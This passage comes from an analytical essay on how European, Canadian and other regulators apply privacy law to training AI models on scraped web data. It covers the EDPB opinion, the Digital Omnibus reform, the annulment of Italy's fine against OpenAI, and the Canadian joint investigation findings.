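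Under this guidance, the newspaper and the football forum would probably pass with good filtering, and the arthritis forum probably would not. Nobody can be sure, because the EDPB leaves nearly everything to case-by-case assessment and sets no threshold for how much personal data is too much. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* (Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues) reports that companies welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest but had hoped for practical solutions and were only "partway there".

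### Should legitimate interest be enough?

The main argument for relying on legitimate interests is that consent cannot work at the scale of the web. A crawl covers billions of pages, and many of the people named on them left no contact details. To ask for their consent, a developer would have to identify them, which means gathering more personal data than training requires. People may also withdraw consent at any time, and the developer could not easily remove their data from a trained model. If the law required consent, training on the open web would in effect be illegal in Europe.

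This shows that consent is impractical, but not that the developer's interest outweighs everyone else's. A developer could also train on less data or pay for licensed text. But licensing does not solve the whole problem, because a newspaper that sells its archive has not asked the people in its articles for consent either.

Critics argue that people do not expect companies to train on what they post. The EDPB gives expectations a key role and warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself make people expect it. It also notes that people who feel watched may stop speaking freely. Developers can answer that most people now know AI companies scrape the web. The GDPR's preamble refers to what people expect "at the time and in the context of the collection", which a developer might read as the date of the crawl rather than the date of the post. That reading seems self-serving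 for a forum post from 2009, whose writer may have forgotten it and could not have known it would be used to train a chatbot.

A company can more easily meet people's expectations about how their data will be used when the data comes from its own service. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis, partly because Meta had told users beforehand and let them object. A company that scrapes other people's websites would find it very hard to notify everyone whose data it collects.

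Sensitive data is the most serious legal problem for scraping. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban in Article 9 covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Taken literally, the ruling would make almost any large crawl unlawful. Public availability alone does not lift the ban, since the exception for public data requires that the person clearly meant to publish it. The EDPB repeats the ruling but leaves sensitive data out of its analysis. Developers can point to a 2019 judgment in which the same court did not expect Google to check every page for sensitive data before listing it, only to act within its powers when someone asked. Whether that reasoning extends to language models is unsettled, and removing a fact from a model is harder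 than removing a link from a search engine.

The same difficulty weakens the right to object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls that right "largely theoretical" once a model has been trained on the data. The EDPB's waiting period and advance opt-out would help, but only people who know about the scraping can use them. The GDPR's standard right to object is also weaker than an opt-out, because the person must give reasons relating to their situation and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

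Legitimate interest seems defensible for text where personal details are incidental, if the developer filters the text and gives people time to opt out. It is much harder to defend for a crawl that collects everything.

### If a company trained a model unlawfully

A developer that fails the test might still argue that the finished model contains no personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to it. Hamburg's regulator had taken roughly this view of language models, but the EDPB did not accept it as a general rule. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chances of extracting personal data about anyone in the training set and of getting such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

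Pythia, the research model that reproduced some of the email addresses in its training data, would presumably fail this demanding standard. A filter on a chatbot's answers lowers the risk from queries but doesn't protect against someone who has the model's weights, so a model that anyone can download may need tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use. The developer also has to document its case. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

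When a model retains personal data, a regulator can act against both the training and the later use. It can fine the developer, restrict processing, or order it to delete part of the dataset, the whole dataset, or the model, as long as the order is proportionate. If the developer then relies on legitimate interest to run the model, any unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test. Italian law goes further and bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

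The EDPB expects a clinic that builds its chatbot on another company's model to check the source of the training data and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. It expects a more detailed check where the risks to people are greater. The EDPB does not say what the clinic should do if the developer refuses to provide this information.

If the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful under the GDPR, although the regulator can still penalize the developer for the training. A developer could therefore keep benefiting from data it had no right to use. The high standard for anonymity makes this harder but not impossible.

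### Reform

Canada and Japan have both considered loosening their rules. Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, would have let companies use personal information without consent if they had a legitimate interest that outweighed any adverse effect on the individual and a reasonable person would expect the use. Scrapers would have had the same trouble meeting the expectation condition as they have in Europe. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and later that year Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, promised new privacy legislation.

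In March 2025, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) proposed letting businesses share personal data, and acquire sensitive information that is already public, without consent if they use the data only to produce statistics. The exemption would include AI development that the PPC could class as statistical work. It would remove much of the legal problem behind the PPC's 2023 notice to OpenAI.

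The European Commission proposed its own change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that a draft of 15 April 2026 from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, rejected the article. It also notes that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor had supported the article in February, on condition that it came with safeguards. The draft of 21 May left it out too, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By September, a leaked text from the new Irish presidency had brought the idea back as Article 88bis, according to ETUCE's *Students are not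 for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions that strongly criticises the text.

Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that several governments objected: Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia complained that the GDPR should not single out one technology. The Council still agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had pressed for more deregulation, not stricter privacy rules, and its complaints concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

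KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the text. Companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, but they would still have to carry out the balancing test. People could object regardless of the legal basis a company used. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only if its presence was incidental. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

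The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who were never their customers, and even for data that is decades old. That probably goes too far, since the legal basis that the Council's text refers to includes a balancing of interests. But a company would certainly cite the new article as evidence of how lawmakers wanted that balance to come out. The group is more convincing when it says that the added safeguards change little, because the right to object already applies whenever a company relies on legitimate interest.

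The exception for leftover sensitive data may matter more than the article on legitimate interest that has drawn the protests, because developers already rely on legitimate interest. The exception would largely remove the threat that the Court of Justice's ruling on mixed datasets currently poses to almost every large crawl.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. Its two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and disagree about the aim. Ströbele Romero quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

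## What have the authorities done since Tokyo?

The regulators who had met in Tokyo continued to apply existing rules to OpenAI while lawmakers debated new ones. Italy fined the company €15 million in November 2024, but a court annulled the fine sixteen months later. In May 2026, four Canadian regulators agreed that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it trained its early models, but disagreed about whether it had since corrected the violation.

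### Italy's fine

The Garante adopted decision no. 755 on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that later reviewed the decision, lists the Garante's findings. OpenAI had:

- failed to notify the Garante of the data breach of 20 March 2023
- failed to show that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started processing personal data
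- given people inadequate information in its privacy policy
- launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages
- failed to run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content it would approve beforehand. According to AFP's *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros after ChatGPT probe* (2024), the authority considered the company's cooperative attitude when setting the fine.

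The Garante's finding on training was narrower than the one in its emergency order of March 2023. It had said then that OpenAI had no appropriate legal basis, but now it said that the company could not prove it had chosen one in time. The dates support this, since the first draft of the impact assessment that OpenAI gave the Garante was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. The finding did not settle whether legitimate interest can justify scraping the web, so that question would have remained open even if the decision had stood.

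The list does not include false statements about people, a central complaint in 2023. They were presumably the one infringement that the Garante considered ongoing and had sent to the Irish regulator.

### Why the court annulled it

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that the company provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court accepted the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, and annulled the decision. It did not rule on the other nine, which included the legal basis for training, the age checks and the size of the fine.

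The outcome depended on a few dates. OpenAI registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, but registration does not by itself create an establishment under the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the company must also carry on real activity there through stable arrangements. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings less than three weeks earlier, on 26 January, and reached its decision more than eight months after that recognition.

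From February 2024, the one-stop-shop rule gave Ireland the lead on OpenAI's cross-border cases, but the GDPR does not specify what happens to cases already open at that point. The judge, Damiana Colla, therefore relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which she treated as authoritative although it is not binding. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the previous authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had not, so in her view it should have sent the whole case to Ireland in February 2024.

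The Garante argued that it had handed over what it needed to, because continuing infringements belonged to Ireland but it could still punish those that had ended before February 2024. It relied on a passage in which the EDPB describes its opinion as dealing "mainly" with continuing infringements. Colla read "mainly" as showing that the opinion covered other infringements too. She also objected that, under the Garante's distinction, a court would have to examine how long each infringement had lasted before it could say which authority was competent, and one investigation could be divided between two countries. She noted that other European authorities had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

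The judgment does not affect the events of 2023. Colla accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened the penalty case, and noted that the GDPR still lets any authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Italy could therefore issue another emergency order against a company based in Dublin, but fining the company would be harder.

### Can anyone still punish the launch?

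In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland's DPC to take up the alleged infringements because, in its view, the file "merely changes hands". In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because a lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. The court explained why Italy no longer had jurisdiction over the case but did not show that it had passed to Ireland.

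OpenAI's failure to report the breach, for example, seems to have no connection to Ireland, because the 72-hour deadline passed before its Irish subsidiary legally existed. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force had also written in 2024 that pending cases should move to the lead authority if they concerned continuing infringements, which fits the Garante's reading better than the court's. Colla's rule is easy to apply, though, because anyone can check the date of a decision.

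Christakis and Monga worry most that other companies might copy the sequence. A dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up a month before the first fine, every pending case would have to move, perhaps to an authority with no power over what had happened earlier. They suggest the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

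The Garante could appeal to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. It apparently had not done so by late November 2026, when the annulment was still the last entry in the timeline of Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also does not seem to have announced an inquiry into OpenAI, but it has been more active with other companies. In February 2026 it opened a large-scale inquiry into X, after reports that people could prompt its chatbot Grok to generate sexualised images of real people, including children. The inquiry covers, among other things, the legal basis for processing and whether X assessed the risks beforehand. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, the DPC said it had spent recent weeks in contact with several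 global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

### What the Canadian regulators found

Canada's federal regulator and those of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta published their report on 6 May 2026, three years after they began their joint investigation. They interviewed OpenAI employees, with some interviews held at its San Francisco headquarters, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began.

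OpenAI disputed the regulators' jurisdiction here too, partly because it had no establishment or employees in Canada before ChatGPT's launch. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners rejected this. A foreign company needs only a "real and substantial connection" to Canada for the federal law to apply, and OpenAI had millions of users there.

The table compares their findings with the eight concerns in the Tokyo statement. It draws on the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The periods in brackets start from the report's publication, so the last ended on 6 November 2026.

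| Concern in the Tokyo statement | Finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | What OpenAI has changed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No valid consent to train on scraped pages or users' chats | A notice about training before a signed-out user's first prompt (three months) |
| Security | Not examined as a separate issue | |
| Accuracy and fairness | No assessment of how accurate answers about people were; weak warnings | Web search with sources; tests that include questions about people |
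| Transparency | Unclear that training data could include blogs, forums and social media | A blog post for Canadians (at once); a fuller help article (three months) |
| Documentation | Québec: poor records of how OpenAI informed people or got their consent | Further recommendations from Québec |
| Individual rights | Inadequate access, correction and deletion | Blocking of single details about public figures; clearer data exports (six months) |
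| Supply chain | Customers' uses of the models outside the investigation | |
| Limits on collection | Scraping far too broad | A filter that masks names, phone numbers and other details before training |

The regulators also found that OpenAI had released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal data, though it has since adopted one.

They objected to how OpenAI had collected the data, but not to its purpose in building ChatGPT. More than 99% of the material for the main stage of training came from publicly accessible web pages, including forums where people discuss their health or politics and make false claims about each other. OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators answered that implied consent does not cover sensitive information or uses people would not reasonably expect, and that hardly anyone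 at the time expected their information to be used to train models.

The regulators accepted that training on users' chats was useful and proportionate, because OpenAI separated the chats from users' accounts and filtered out some personal details. The three regulators still required express consent, because sensitive information could get through and many users did not know that human trainers might read their conversations. Québec's regulator wanted training on chats switched off by default. In Italy, OpenAI had relied on legitimate interest for the same practice.

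The investigation gave an unusually clear account of how OpenAI handles requests to see, correct or delete personal information. The company searches its training data but hands over personal information only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking. Someone with a common name may learn only that the name appears in the data. If OpenAI cannot correct a false statement, it adds the person's verified details to a blocklist that keeps them out of answers. OpenAI says it cannot yet make a trained model unlearn personal details, so it handles deletion requests with the same blocklist and filters the details out of future training. The nurse whom a chatbot falsely called a thief would therefore get at most a block, and perhaps nothing if many people share her name.

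The regulators were particularly critical of the decision to launch. They cited an OpenAI co-founder who had said that the model's tendency to make things up was the team's biggest concern, and that the team released the model because it seemed somewhat more factual than others in limited tests.

### Four regulators, different outcomes

All four considered the complaint well-founded, but they applied different laws to what OpenAI had done since. The federal regulator declared the matter "conditionally resolved". It gave weight to the new filter, to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and to the public's greater familiarity with AI training. British Columbia and Alberta, whose laws are more specific about consent, left it unresolved. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for scraped data and could not obtain it. Québec considered the purposes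 of collection, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, and consent and data retention unresolved. It made no finding on transparency or accuracy, because its law differs too much on both.

The federal outcome is open to criticism. If people now expect companies to train on their posts, that is largely because companies did so without asking. The regulators also took OpenAI's new safeguards into account without assessing the later models, so the resolution depends heavily on the company's own evidence. OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

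The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta concluded that the models had no lawful basis in their provinces, yet they responded with recommendations and monitoring. Unlike the federal regulator, they can issue binding orders, but an order to stop using scraped data would probably have made ChatGPT unavailable there.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings and said it had complied with the law in most respects. In his office's news release, Privacy Commissioner of Canada Philippe Dufresne repeated the position taken in Tokyo that current privacy laws apply to AI, and called for updated laws.

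### The other inquiries

The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT published a report in May 2024 with only preliminary views, since the national investigations were still under way. The task force rejected two of OpenAI's recurring arguments, though its views do not bind courts. It said that a company cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by claiming that compliance is technically impossible, and that warning users about errors does not by itself satisfy the duty of accuracy.

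The French and German authorities opened investigations but have not published a decision on ChatGPT's launch. In the United States, the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for documents in July 2023, asking about false statements about real people, among other things. Two years later, it had not announced a complaint or settlement. Japan's PPC issued a notice in June 2023 as guidance, not as part of a penalty case, but reserved the right to take further action.

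The UK's ICO investigated My AI, a chatbot that the social media company Snap had built on OpenAI's technology. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, particularly children. Snap redid the assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

### More guidance than decisions

The day after the Rome ruling, Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, reviewed the authorities' record in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Authorities across Europe had opened investigations in 2023, and some had received several complaints. After the Italian fine, an official from another country told him that that country's decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear imminently, but it never appeared. Meanwhile, the authorities kept publishing guidance on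 scraping and training. The annulment left Europe with no final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

This is right about ChatGPT, but the Garante has fined other chatbot companies. In 2025 it fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, as Radiocor's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026) reports. The findings included poor information for users, weak protection of minors and a late impact assessment. The company also appointed an EU representative late, which the GDPR requires only of companies without an EU establishment. The lack of an EU establishment probably explains why Italy could act alone.

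Christakis himself gives the best argument against judging regulators by their fines. Besides the changes OpenAI made after Italy's order, he cites two Irish cases. In June 2024 the DPC persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead almost a year later, with better notices and objection forms and additional technical safeguards. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

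These examples are persuasive because each time a regulator made a specific demand and the company responded to it. Christakis also credits the authorities with helping to push OpenAI into setting up in the EU, which he thinks it would not have done voluntarily. That is less certain, because a company with many European users has commercial reasons to open an office there. It also has a legal reason, since the one-stop-shop lets it deal with a single lead authority instead of dozens. OpenAI also escaped a €15 million fine because of its Irish office.

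### The Roundtable after Tokyo

The G7 authorities have met every year since, with children and AI high on the agenda. In Rome in October 2024, with the Garante as chair, they adopted a statement on AI and children. It covers AI toys and companions that could manipulate a child, and the use of children's data to train AI. In a separate statement, they argued that data protection authorities should have a role in supervising AI, while EU governments were choosing which bodies would enforce the new AI Act.

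They also delivered two of the more concrete items in the Tokyo action plan, a comparison of how G7 countries define anonymised data and related terms, and the case study on synthetic data. Carmine Andrea Trovato discusses the case study in *Rubrica di aggiornamento dell'OGID* (2025), an Italian legal bulletin.

In June 2025, the authorities issued a statement in Ottawa on responsible innovation and children's privacy. They urged companies to build privacy into products from the start, as they had in Tokyo.

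The Paris meeting of June 2026 dealt with agentic AI, which carries out tasks for a user, such as answering email or booking a trip. An agent may need access to a person's messages, calendar and payment details, and it can pass them to other services without asking each time. That makes it harder to tell which company is responsible for a disclosure, a question the authorities had raised about the AI supply chain in 2023.

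They also adopted a statement on age assurance, meaning methods of checking or estimating a user's age. The Tokyo statement had not mentioned age checks. The FTC is due to chair the Roundtable in 2027.
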